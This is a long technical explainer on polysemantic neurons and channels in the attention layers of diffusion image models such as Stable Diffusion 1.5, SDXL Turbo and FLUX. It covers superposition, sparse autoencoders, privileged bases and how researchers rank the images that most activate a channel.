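# Polysemantic Neurons and Channels in the Attention Layers of Diffusion Image Models

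## Channels and neurons in a diffusion model's attention blocks

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts. Most known cases come from image classifiers and language models, but text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion may have them too. The attention blocks in these generators relate regions of the picture to one another and to the words of the prompt. These blocks store their results as long lists of numbers. Each entry in a list is called a channel, and a single channel can increase for pictures that seem unrelated. Few researchers have studied these channels directly, so much of the evidence that they are polysemantic comes from other kinds of network and may not apply to diffusion models.

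### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a smaller version called a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into a picture. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the encoder cuts height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each remaining position. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers. The diffusion process runs entirely at that smaller size, and the decoder produces the pixels at the end.

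The diffusion part of the model learns to remove noise. For each training picture, the training program draws a time-step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000 and mixes the picture's latent $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar{\alpha}_t$ comes from a fixed schedule. At small $t$ it lies close to 1 and the latent is nearly clean; towards $t = 1{,}000$ it approaches 0 and little but noise remains. A network known as a U-Net takes in the noisy latent, the time-step and the prompt, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the U-Net's weights to reduce the average squared error of that estimate:

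$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the U-Net, and $\tau(y)$ is the list of vectors that a text encoder makes from the prompt, one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise. The U-Net estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the cycle repeats with a smaller $t$. The sampler can skip most of the 1,000 time-steps. Cywiński and Deja (2025) recorded the network's activity over 50 steps for *SAeUron*, their method for removing unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studies SDXL Turbo, a larger related model that needs between one and four steps. Many samplers also run the U-Net twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference between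 the two estimates so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

A channel therefore takes many values while the model generates one picture. In a layer with 16 × 16 positions, it takes 25,600 values over 50 steps with two runs per step. Ranking pictures by how strongly they excite a channel requires deciding which of these values to use and how to combine them.

### One vector's path through the block

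The U-Net, named for its shape, shrinks the map of positions stage by stage, then enlarges it back to full size. Shortcuts carry information from each shrinking stage to its enlarging counterpart. Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet*, a configuration page for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 network, lists channel widths of 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,280 for the four stages. The whole network has about 860 million parameters, according to *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025), which retrains the same design from scratch. Most stages alternate between residual blocks, which consist mainly of convolutions, and attention blocks.

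One attention block in the upsampling half of the network is named up_blocks.1.attentions.1 in code, or up.1.1 for short. Cywiński and Deja give the shape of its output as 16 × 16 × 1,280 (height × width × channels). Each of the 256 positions corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel patch of a 512 × 512 pixel image and holds a vector of 1,280 numbers. Channel 25, for example, consists of the twenty-fifth number in each vector, and these 256 numbers can be drawn as a 16 × 16 greyscale image.

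The block first normalises its input. Stable Diffusion divides the channels into 32 groups, here of 40 channels each, and rescales each group to a standard mean and spread across the whole map. A channel's value after this step depends partly on the other 39 channels in its group. The input projection, a 1 × 1 convolution, then multiplies the vector at each position by the same matrix. Each of the 1,280 output channels is a weighted sum of all 1,280 input channels, so channel 25 after the projection has no particular correspondence to channel 25 before it.

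The block then treats the map as a list of 256 vectors and applies self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, compared with the keys of all positions, yields a set of weights that sum to one, and the position receives the average of all the values under those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

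The network does this in eight separate heads, each with its own $d = 160$ coordinates of the query, key and value. The block multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds the product to the patch's vector. The vector for a patch of fur can thus take in information from a patch that shows an ear.

Cross-attention uses the same formula, and the query still comes from the image position, but the keys and values come from the prompt's token vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each token vector has 768 coordinates. The block again adds the result to the image position's vector, which is how the prompt's content influences the image.

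The feed-forward layer works on each position alone. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, applies a non-linear function, and projects the outcome back to 1,280 numbers. In Stable Diffusion the non-linearity is a gated one called GEGLU: the layer computes two numbers for each hidden unit, passes one of them through a smooth threshold, and multiplies the two. Surkov and colleagues point out that such a unit can take negative as well as positive values, which matters when one ranks units by strength. (Rombach and colleagues' own table of the block lists the feed-forward layer before cross-attention. *A Closer Look at Parameter-Efficient Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the order given here, which is also that of the released code.)

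Finally an output projection, another 1 × 1 convolution, mixes the channels once more, and the block adds the outcome to the vector that came in. Surkov and colleagues write this last step as

$$D^{out}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \mathcal{T}(D^{in}, c)_{ij}$$

where $i$ and $j$ mark the position, $c$ stands for the text embedding, and $\mathcal{T}$ is everything the block has computed. The running signal $D$ often goes by the name of residual stream. In SDXL Turbo the structure is the same, except that one block contains ten rounds of self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layer between the two projections.

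Surkov and colleagues analyse the update $\mathcal{T}$, which is the block's own contribution. Cywiński and Deja analyse $D^{out}$, the signal that the block passes to the next one. Because of this addition, $D^{out}$ also contains the output of earlier layers, so one of its channels can respond strongly to cats even if the attention block contributed nothing to that response.

*FRDiff* (2023) describes the U-Net's residual blocks as adding a time-step signal to their activations, while the attention blocks receive no such signal directly. An attention block's channels still vary with the time-step because the block's input does.

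Newer generators, such as FLUX, often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, turns each into a vector (a visual token), and sends these vectors through a long stack of layers of constant width, without the U-Net's shrinking and growing stages. In FLUX, text and image tokens attend to one another in a single operation, with no separate cross-attention step. The channel is still the unit of analysis in these models. Surkov and colleagues sampled layer 18 of one FLUX model as a map of 64 × 64 positions with 3,072 numbers at each. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of diffusion transformers, likewise starts from the residual-stream vector of a visual token and calls its coordinates activation channels.

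### Four things that go by the name of "neuron" or "channel"

A paper might use "neuron" or "channel" to mean any of several kinds of number in the path just described. The counts below are for a Stable Diffusion 1.5 block that is 1,280 channels wide.

| What the word refers to | How many | Where it takes a value |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate of the block's output | 1,280 | At each image position |
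| Query, key or value coordinate | 1,280 of each per attention layer, in eight heads | At each image position; at each prompt token for the keys and values of cross-attention |
| Hidden unit of the feed-forward layer | 5,120 | At each image position |
| Single weight | 1,638,400 in one 1,280 × 1,280 matrix | Nowhere: it is constant after training |

Strictly, a "channel" is one coordinate of the output. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) uses the word this way when it describes optimising images to excite single channels of up.1.1, but it also calls channel 25 of that layer "raw feature 25".

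Query, key and value coordinates are internal to the attention operation. Surkov and colleagues mention them as possible objects of analysis but do not analyse them. In cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the prompt, so for a given prompt they are the same at every time-step and for every picture. No picture, real or optimised, can therefore excite a cross-attention value coordinate.

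"Neuron" usually means a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Surkov and colleagues compare their method with "neurons", meaning the 51,200 GEGLU units in one SDXL Turbo block (5,120 in each of its ten layers). Unlike the output channels, these units come after a non-linearity, so evidence about neurons does not necessarily hold for channels.

A weight, unlike a channel or neuron, is the strength of one connection, and it has no activation that could respond to a cat or a car. People sometimes confuse them because some work on concept removal targets individual weights. Cywiński and Deja cite two such methods, SalUn and SHS, which select parameters to retrain, one by saliency maps and the other by the sensitivity of connections. Finding that certain weights matter for a concept is weak evidence about whether any channel is polysemantic, since every channel draws on more than a thousand weights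 at each projection.

### Polysemantic and monosemantic units

A unit is monosemantic if only one concept can make it respond strongly, and polysemantic if two or more unrelated concepts can each do this. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories. AISafety.info, an educational website, describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

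AISafety.info explains how to test whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars is detecting a property they share, such as sleekness. If it were detecting sleekness, a large and varied set of images that excite it should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. Researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars, which counts against sleekness. Such experiments cannot exclude every shared property, so the label "polysemantic" is always a judgement that no shared property is apparent.

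Judging whether a channel is polysemantic is harder than the cat-and-car case suggests. A channel that responds to roses, tulips and daisies probably represents flowers. One that responds to roses, lace and sunsets may be polysemantic, or it may represent a visual feature with no everyday name, perhaps a certain soft pink gradient. Image generators have to represent many such features, including textures, lighting and the placement of things in the frame. Claims that a diffusion channel is polysemantic therefore deserve more suspicion than the same claims about a classifier, which is trained to tell named categories apart.

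The leading explanation for why a network would attach unrelated concepts to one unit is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has channels by representing them as overlapping directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions and the channels are only the axes, it might be better to look for the directions. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that they train on the activations of a finished model without changing that model's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning.

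An SAE has two halves. Let $h$ be the activation vector at one image position, with $d$ coordinates. In the notation of Surkov and colleagues, the encoder computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(W^{enc}(h - b_{pre}) + b_{act}\right)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the result:

$$h' = W^{dec}s + b_{pre}$$

The vector $s$ has one entry for each SAE feature, and there are more features than channels. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Surkov and colleagues and Cywiński and Deja both use a variant that keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $W^{dec}$ contains the $d$ numbers that define one feature's direction, so the rebuilt vector $h'$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Training reduces the squared difference between $h$ and $h'$, with an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating.

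For SDXL Turbo, $d$ is 1,280, and Surkov and colleagues chose 5,120 features, four times the number of channels. One feed-forward layer also has 5,120 neurons, but they are unrelated to the features. They generated pictures from 1.5 million prompts and collected the update vectors at all 256 positions, which gave 384 million training vectors per block. One SAE serves all positions of a block. They trained SAEs for the four of the model's eleven attention blocks whose removal changed the picture most, and *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) still uses SAEs on four cross-attention blocks of the same model. A smaller $k$ makes each vector easier to read but loses more of it in the rebuilding. Surkov and colleagues' early SAEs allowed 10 active features per position, and their best ones allowed 160.

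Reading a raw channel is a special case of projecting the vector onto a direction. For channel 25, the direction has a one in the twenty-fifth place and zeros everywhere else. An SAE feature also measures the vector along a direction, but that direction is learned and can point anywhere, and the feature is zero unless it is among the strongest at that position. SAE features are therefore a natural comparison for raw units, and later sections use them as one.

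An SAE's training rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and nothing in the training objective refers to human concepts. Its features tend to be easier to interpret, but this is an empirical finding that may not hold for a particular feature. Surkov and colleagues allow for such exceptions by defining polysemanticity to cover any "single neuron or feature" that encodes several unrelated concepts.

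## Why one channel can carry several concepts

A channel may respond to several unrelated concepts for either of two reasons. One is superposition, in which the layer represents more concepts than it has channels, so some concepts have to share. The other is misalignment. The layer may have enough channels and give each concept its own direction, but these directions may not line up with the channels because nothing in the network's arithmetic requires them to. A mixed channel looks much the same in both cases. The right change of axes would separate the concepts in every misaligned channel at once, but no change of axes can remove superposition.

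### More concepts than channels

Suppose a layer with two channels represents fur, brickwork and water by the directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), which have length one and are 120° apart. The vector at an image position is the sum of the directions of the concepts present there, each multiplied by the concept's strength. At strength 1, fur and brickwork each raise the second channel by 0.5, while water lowers it by 1. The images with the highest values in that channel would therefore include both cats and walls, but they would not show that the channel also responds to water.

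A later layer can still separate the concepts by taking the dot product of the vector with each concept's direction and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| What the position shows | The two channels | Dot products (fur, brickwork, water) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and brickwork | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
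| Fur and water | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each concept leaks into the readings of the others. Researchers call this interference. When only one concept is present, the leakage is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, both readings drop to half. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle and points out that all three concepts together cancel to zero, so no later layer could distinguish them from a position where none is present.

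These failures are tolerable if they are rare, which is why sparse concepts (those absent most of the time) favour superposition. If fur, brickwork and water each appear independently at 1% of positions, only about 1% of the positions that show any of them show more than one. If each appears at half of all positions, the figure is 57%. The benefit is easiest to calculate for two concepts in a single channel, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues let each be present with probability $p$. Dropping one concept gives an expected squared error of $p$, while keeping both gives $2p^2$, because the layer errs only when both are present. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ it makes the error fifty times smaller.

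Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of artificial concept strengths $x$ into fewer hidden numbers $h$ and then to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one concept's direction. In one experiment, the networks had 20 concepts of decreasing importance and only five hidden numbers. When all concepts were present all the time, the trained networks represented only the five most important. As the concepts became rarer, the networks represented more of them along overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. When the concepts were equally important, these arrangements included the triangle above. Networks without the ReLU never used overlapping directions,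 because in a purely linear network the interference always raises the training loss by more than representing the extra concept lowers it.

An example with two channels exaggerates the cost for a real layer. For $d$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the average squared overlap between two directions is at least

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}$$

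For the triangle this gives 0.25, an overlap of 0.5, so no three directions in a plane can do better than the triangle. For 5,120 concepts in 1,280 channels the bound is about 0.0006, or a typical overlap of 0.024. Suppose a layer came close to this bound, and the leakages had random signs and so partly cancelled. Ten other concepts at full strength would then disturb a reading of 1 by about 0.08. With 160 others, the number of active features per position in Surkov and colleagues' best SAEs, the disturbance would be about 0.3. If every other concept were present, it would be 1.7, making the reading useless. So a wide layer can hold several times as many concepts as channels, provided few are present at any one position.

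### Who gets a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of concept $i$, with direction $w_i$, as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

This is the fraction of a dimension that the concept has to itself. It equals 1 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all others and 0 if the layer doesn't represent the concept. In the triangle, each concept has $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$. The three add up to 2, the number of channels, which is the maximum total for any arrangement.

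Scherlis and colleagues then worked out the best division for a toy network that computes a weighted sum of its squared inputs. The most important concepts should get a full dimension each and the least important should get nothing. Those in between should share. How many fall in between depends on the kurtosis $k$ of the inputs, a measure of how far a quantity consists of rare large values. A concept of importance $v$ shares a dimension if

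$$\frac{2}{k-1}\lambda < v < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on the size of the budget. At $k = 3$, the kurtosis of a bell curve, the range is empty and no concept ever shares. At $k = 21$ it runs from a tenth of $\lambda$ up to $\lambda$. If anything like this holds in an image generator, the concepts that matter most to the picture should have clean directions, and the strange mixtures should consist of secondary ones.

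Superposition also gives a reason why one channel might combine seemingly unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to give perpendicular directions to concepts that occur together, and to let concepts that exclude each other interfere. Sharing a channel causes the least error when the concepts never occur together. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, mention a beak and a car mirror as such a pair, and one channel of the image classifier they studied fires for both digital clocks and cauliflower. In a diffusion model, interference would depend on how often two concepts occur at the same image position, and a picture of a parrot on a car could have the beak and the mirror at widely separated positions.

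### Clean directions on tilted axes

Without water, the two remaining concepts, fur and brickwork, fit into two channels without overlap, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still perpendicular, so interference is still zero and no information is lost. Yet the second channel again responds equally to fur and brickwork, and more strongly than it did in the triangle. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to explain why they define superposition by the overlap of directions and not by the behaviour of neurons.

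Whether such a rotation can happen unnoticed depends on the operations that write to the layer and read from it. For the value channels of an attention head, it can. Let $X$ contain the vectors of all image positions, one per row, and let $A$ be the head's table of attention weights. The matrix $W_V$ turns each vector of 1,280 numbers into the head's 160 value channels, and $W_O$ turns the result back into 1,280 numbers. The head contributes

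$$A\,X\,W_V\,W_O$$

Let $R$ be any rotation of the 160 value channels. A rotation followed by its reverse does nothing, so $R R^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, and one may insert it anywhere:

$$A\,X\,(W_V R)(R^{\top} W_O) = A\,X\,W_V\,W_O$$

A network with the matrices $W_V R$ and $R^{\top} W_O$ generates the same pictures as the original, apart from rounding errors, but each of its value channels is a blend of up to 160 of the original ones. If the original had one concept per value channel, the new network's value channels are all polysemantic, even though there are enough of them to give each concept its own. Any invertible matrix can replace $R$ if its inverse replaces $R^{\top}$. The only restriction is that the matrix cannot mix value channels from different heads, because each head has its own weights $A$ and mixing would change the output. The same argument applies to cross-attention,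 with the prompt's token vectors in place of $X$.

Queries and keys affect the result only through their dot products, and rotating both by the same $R$ leaves these unchanged:

$$(X W_Q R)(X W_K R)^{\top} = X W_Q\, R R^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} X^{\top} = X W_Q W_K^{\top} X^{\top}$$

Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes the dot product directly from the projected queries and keys, so their axes are as arbitrary as those of the values. FLUX and some other diffusion transformers restrict the choice of axes. They scale each query and key to a standard size, then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change their sizes, but it generally changes the dot product because the learned factors act on individual coordinates. FLUX also encodes position by grouping the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle that depends on the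 position. An additional rotation within one pair is compatible with this encoding, but a rotation that mixes pairs with different turning speeds is not. FLUX applies neither operation to the values, so their axes remain arbitrary.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, present polysemanticity in general as a consequence of this freedom to change coordinates. They write that a network that stores "noun", "singular" and "animal" on three separate axes could store them along three skewed directions instead, without any visible change in behaviour. They add that this holds only if no non-linear function intervenes, but their own example does not meet that condition. The mixed neurons they cite come from the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and that layer's values have just passed through a ReLU. A free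 choice of axes therefore does not explain those neurons, and superposition or accident is a more likely cause.

Polysemanticity is the observed response of one unit to several concepts, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. If a layer represents more concepts than it has channels, some channels have to respond to several. But mixed channels are not proof of superposition, since they also occur in a layer with few concepts when the concept directions do not line up with individual channels. The success of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not proof either. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary methods can recover interpretable features from a layer that has no superposition.

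### What ties meaning to single channels

A layer has a privileged basis if something about the network makes the layer's channels different from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a layer, and argue that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only there.

Feed-forward neurons meet this condition most clearly. The GEGLU function acts on every hidden unit separately, so a rotation of the hidden units before the function and a reverse rotation after it would give a different output. One can reorder the units, or scale one half of the gate up and the outgoing weights down, but little else. A privileged basis still does not guarantee one concept per neuron. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a toy network with ten concepts and five neurons. With common concepts, individual neurons specialised in individual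 concepts. As the concepts became rarer, more neurons took on several, and some networks had neurons of both kinds. (The published solutions are the best of 1,000 training runs each, so a typical run may be less tidy.)

In a U-Net, the channels of an attention block's output are privileged axes because of the layers that follow. The output usually goes to a residual block, which starts with group normalisation, an activation function and a convolution, in that order. The activation function singles out the channels because it acts on each one separately and is nonlinear around zero. The normalisation alone would do little, because any rotation within a group of channels that preserves the group's mean also preserves its spread. The learned scale for each channel would not matter either if a matrix came next, since the matrix could absorb it. The residual block also has a shortcut that carries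 the same signal around the activation function, so some of what later layers receive does not depend on the choice of axes. The tendency for features to align with channels is therefore probably weaker than in the feed-forward layer.

Diffusion transformers have no such residual blocks between their attention layers, but most of them do scale each channel separately. The network computes one factor per channel from the time-step, and often from a summary of the prompt as well, then multiplies the normalised vector by these factors. Another set of factors scales what each layer adds to the residual stream. If the factors were constant, the neighbouring matrices could absorb them and the axes would again be arbitrary. Because they change with the time-step, a rotation of the axes that preserved the network's output at one stage of denoising would alter it at the next, unless the rotation mixed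 only channels whose factors are always equal.

The optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights during training, can also favour the axes, even where the finished network's arithmetic does not. The evidence comes from language models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 channels, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 channels with extreme values. This was unexpected because every operation that reads or writes the stream is a matrix multiplication, apart from a slight effect of normalisation. A concept should therefore spread over all $m$ channels and contribute roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of its strength to each, or about 3% in this model.

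To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah computed the kurtosis of each vector's values. Arbitrary axes should give about 3. The model's vectors gave far more, but after a random rotation they gave almost exactly 3. The researchers then tested possible causes one at a time. Replacing the normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike made no difference. To test whether rounding errors were responsible, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned just as well, and its stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the extreme values were still present in the coordinates that the layers used. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the update of each weight separately and so treats the axes as special, though they did not consider this proven. Small language models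 trained by plain gradient descent, without the separate rescaling, do not develop a privileged stream, which strengthens the case that Adam is the cause.

Stable Diffusion's developers used a variant of Adam too, so even in its value vectors, features may partly align with individual channels. This alignment may be weak for most channels, though. The kurtosis test detects a minority of channels with massive activations, and a channel can have extreme values without representing a single concept.

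### Mixing by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has a privileged basis and at least as many neurons as concepts. Barez and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues showed this effect, called incidental polysemanticity. It is caused by the random starting weights, which can place a neuron near several concepts at once, as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarises the finding. If training then strengthens whichever neuron starts closest to a concept, one neuron may end up representing two concepts while others represent none.

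Such coincidences are common for the same reason that shared birthdays are. If 1,000 concepts were each assigned at random to one of 5,120 neurons, about 98 pairs of concepts would share a neuron, even though more than four-fifths of the neurons would have no concept. Real training does not assign concepts at random, so this figure only illustrates that concepts can overlap even when there are far more neurons than concepts.

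*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) offers more evidence that the starting point of training affects how much neurons mix concepts. Toy networks whose neurons began with a negative average bias, and so were mostly inactive at first, became about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with an explicit penalty on activity, and had a lower loss. Unlike the penalty, the initial bias doesn't change what training rewards.

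Superposition can also affect components larger than a neuron. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly trained a toy model with fewer than five attention heads to imitate five heads that each did one job. Its geometry strongly resembled that of the toy models with too few hidden numbers. If this happens in real attention blocks, a head's value channels could mix concepts because the head does several jobs.

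### Unrelated by whose standard?

All of this assumes that we can tell which concepts are unrelated, but an observer may miss a property they share, as with the roses, lace and sunsets earlier. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemantic neurons to 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues described "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature. The paper reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are also unrelated.

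In language models, the concepts that excite a neuron may be related only by a shared word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of neurons that respond to several concepts had not checked for this. A neuron that responds to river banks and financial banks may be responding to the word "bank". The same confusion could arise in an image generator's cross-attention, where the value channels depend only on the prompt. A value channel that is high for both construction cranes and wading birds may reflect only the shared spelling, "crane".

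Examining how the network arrives at a response can make the judgement less subjective. Hesse and colleagues compared which channels in the preceding layer contributed to a channel's response to two classes of image. They assumed that the classes shared a concept unless the similarity between these contributions fell below 0.5. The similarity for digital clocks and cauliflower was 0.47, so they counted two concepts. Researchers still have to choose the threshold, and the method needs class labels, which a diffusion model does not have.

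The objection is weakest against the toy models, where the experimenter makes up the concepts as independent random numbers. Scherlis and colleagues remark that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when it combines inputs of that kind. The objection is stronger against superposition in a real generator, because claiming that a layer has more concepts than channels requires counting the concepts. The rotation argument does not require a count, because if one set of value axes matches the right list of concepts, whatever that list is, almost every other set does not.

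### What to expect from each kind of unit

The three kinds of unit in an attention block should therefore be mixed to different degrees and for different reasons.

| Unit | What favours its axis | Expected kind of mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Value channel | At most the optimiser | Mixed even if the head handles few concepts; on average no clearer than a random direction in the same head |
| Block-output channel | The activation function after the block, or per-channel scaling; the optimiser | Partly misaligned, with superposition on top: perhaps a few strong concepts and many weak ones |
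| Feed-forward neuron | Its own non-linearity | One concept, or a small number of strong ones that share the neuron through superposition or accident |

Different evidence would also support each cause. If misalignment is the only cause, a single rotation of the layer should yield channels with one concept each. If superposition is involved, every rotation will leave some channels mixed, and only a dictionary with more entries than channels can separate the concepts. Accidental mixing should depend on the random starting weights, so a second copy of the model trained from different weights should pair different concepts. Superposition would make some pairings recur across copies, because the pairings depend on which concepts rarely appear together in the training images.

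These expectations are extrapolations, since none of the toy models was a diffusion model. The toy models copied between two and a few hundred invented concepts, or computed something simple from them. A diffusion model predicts noise under conditions that change from one time-step to the next, and nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The rotation argument does apply directly to Stable Diffusion, because it follows from the formula for attention. It shows that the value channels could be thoroughly mixed without changing the pictures, but not that training has mixed them.

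## What the images that most activate a channel show

The most direct way to find out what a channel responds to is to run many images through the network and look at those that give the channel its highest values. Researchers call these images dataset examples. For raw channels in Stable Diffusion's attention blocks, the main published examples come from Szokalski and Modrzejewski, who read them as signs of polysemanticity, but a simpler reading fits them about as well.

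### From a collection of images to a ranking

Cywiński and Deja recorded activations while a diffusion model generated pictures from prompts. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) instead encoded existing photographs and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. If the prompt contains the word "cats", a channel's activation may be high because cross-attention has passed the word on to every position, whatever the picture looks like so far. An empty prompt removes this ambiguity.

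The ranking of images depends on how a channel's 256 values in up.1.1 at a given time-step are combined into one number per image. If the channel reaches 5 at four positions in one image and is 0 elsewhere, its average is about 0.08, while in an image where it is 0.5 everywhere, its average is 0.5. Ranking by the average therefore favours backgrounds and overall style, while ranking by the maximum favours small details. Kim and colleagues in effect rank by the average, because they pool the positions first.

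Another option is to rank positions instead of whole images. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts of mixed units in image classifiers, collects the strongest positions from the whole collection, so several can come from the same image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also crops a patch of the image around each position, at the size of the unit's receptive field (the part of the input that can affect it). Cropping works for the convolutional network in that paper, but in an attention block every position can use information from every other, so the receptive field is the whole image and a crop may remove whatever caused the response.

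For diffusion models, researchers usually add a heatmap showing where in each image a feature fires. Cywiński and Deja laid the activations of selected SAE features over the picture and found that features for butterflies fired on the butterfly, whatever its background or style. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, automated this step for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated images from 40,000 prompts, used other networks to outline and name the objects, and gave an SAE feature an object's name if the area shared by the outline and the firing region was more than half the area they covered together. Some of their features fired in one corner or along one edge of the frame regardless of what was there. Without the heatmaps, the top images of such a feature would look like a random assortment.

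Heatmaps may help less with raw channels, because many channels may have no clear region to inspect. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that in FLUX.2-klein, a diffusion transformer, a small set of channels with massive activations follows the outline of the main subject, with an overlap of about 0.5 at the best layer. The channels ranked least important had diffuse activations, and their overlap stayed around 0.2. Channels with a clear region pose a different problem. One that follows the main subject, whatever it is, could have boats, faces and teapots among its top images, and would then look polysemantic even though a single rule describes it.

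### Two raw channels in Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski studied Style50, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had received further training on a collection of stylised pictures. Zhang, Fan and colleagues assembled the collection in *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) to test methods for removing concepts from image generators. They took 400 stock photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and had a commercial service redraw each one in 60 artistic styles. *GUDA* (2026), which traces a model's styles back to its training images, puts the total at about 24,400 images. Style50 covers 50 of the 60 styles.

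The choice of layer, up.1.1, followed Cywiński and Deja, who had trained an SAE for it and found it the best block for removing objects. Szokalski and Modrzejewski generated five images per prompt and at each time-step listed the 20 channels with the highest values. A channel's activity is how often it made the list:

$$A_c(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,c \in \text{Top}_{20}(x_n, t)\,\right]$$

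Here $x_n$ is the $n$th of $N$ recorded cases, and the bracket counts as 1 when channel $c$ is on the list and 0 otherwise. They don't specify how an image's 256 positions enter into the formula. Plotting the result against $t$ gives the channel's activity profile. They kept up to three of the profile's highest peaks, at least 100 time-steps apart, and interpreted the channel separately at each peak, which avoided the need for 1,000 interpretations per channel.

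The profile can mislead for raw channels because the list compares channels with one another. A channel whose values are always large will be on the list for nearly every image, whatever the image shows. With 20 places for 1,280 channels, the average activity is 1.6%. Channel 25 had some activity at every time-step, which could mean that it represents something common or just has a high baseline. Subtracting each channel's average before making the list would help distinguish these explanations. This is less of a problem for SAE features, since most are zero at any given position.

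Channel 25 peaks at time-steps 61, 301 and 421. Its dataset examples are all animals, but of several species, including dogs, cats and bears. Channel 1214 peaks at time-steps 1, 181 and 401. Szokalski and Modrzejewski give one example prompt for it, for a butterfly in the style of Pointillism, and do not describe the other examples. The evidence that channel 1214 is polysemantic therefore comes almost entirely from its optimised images.

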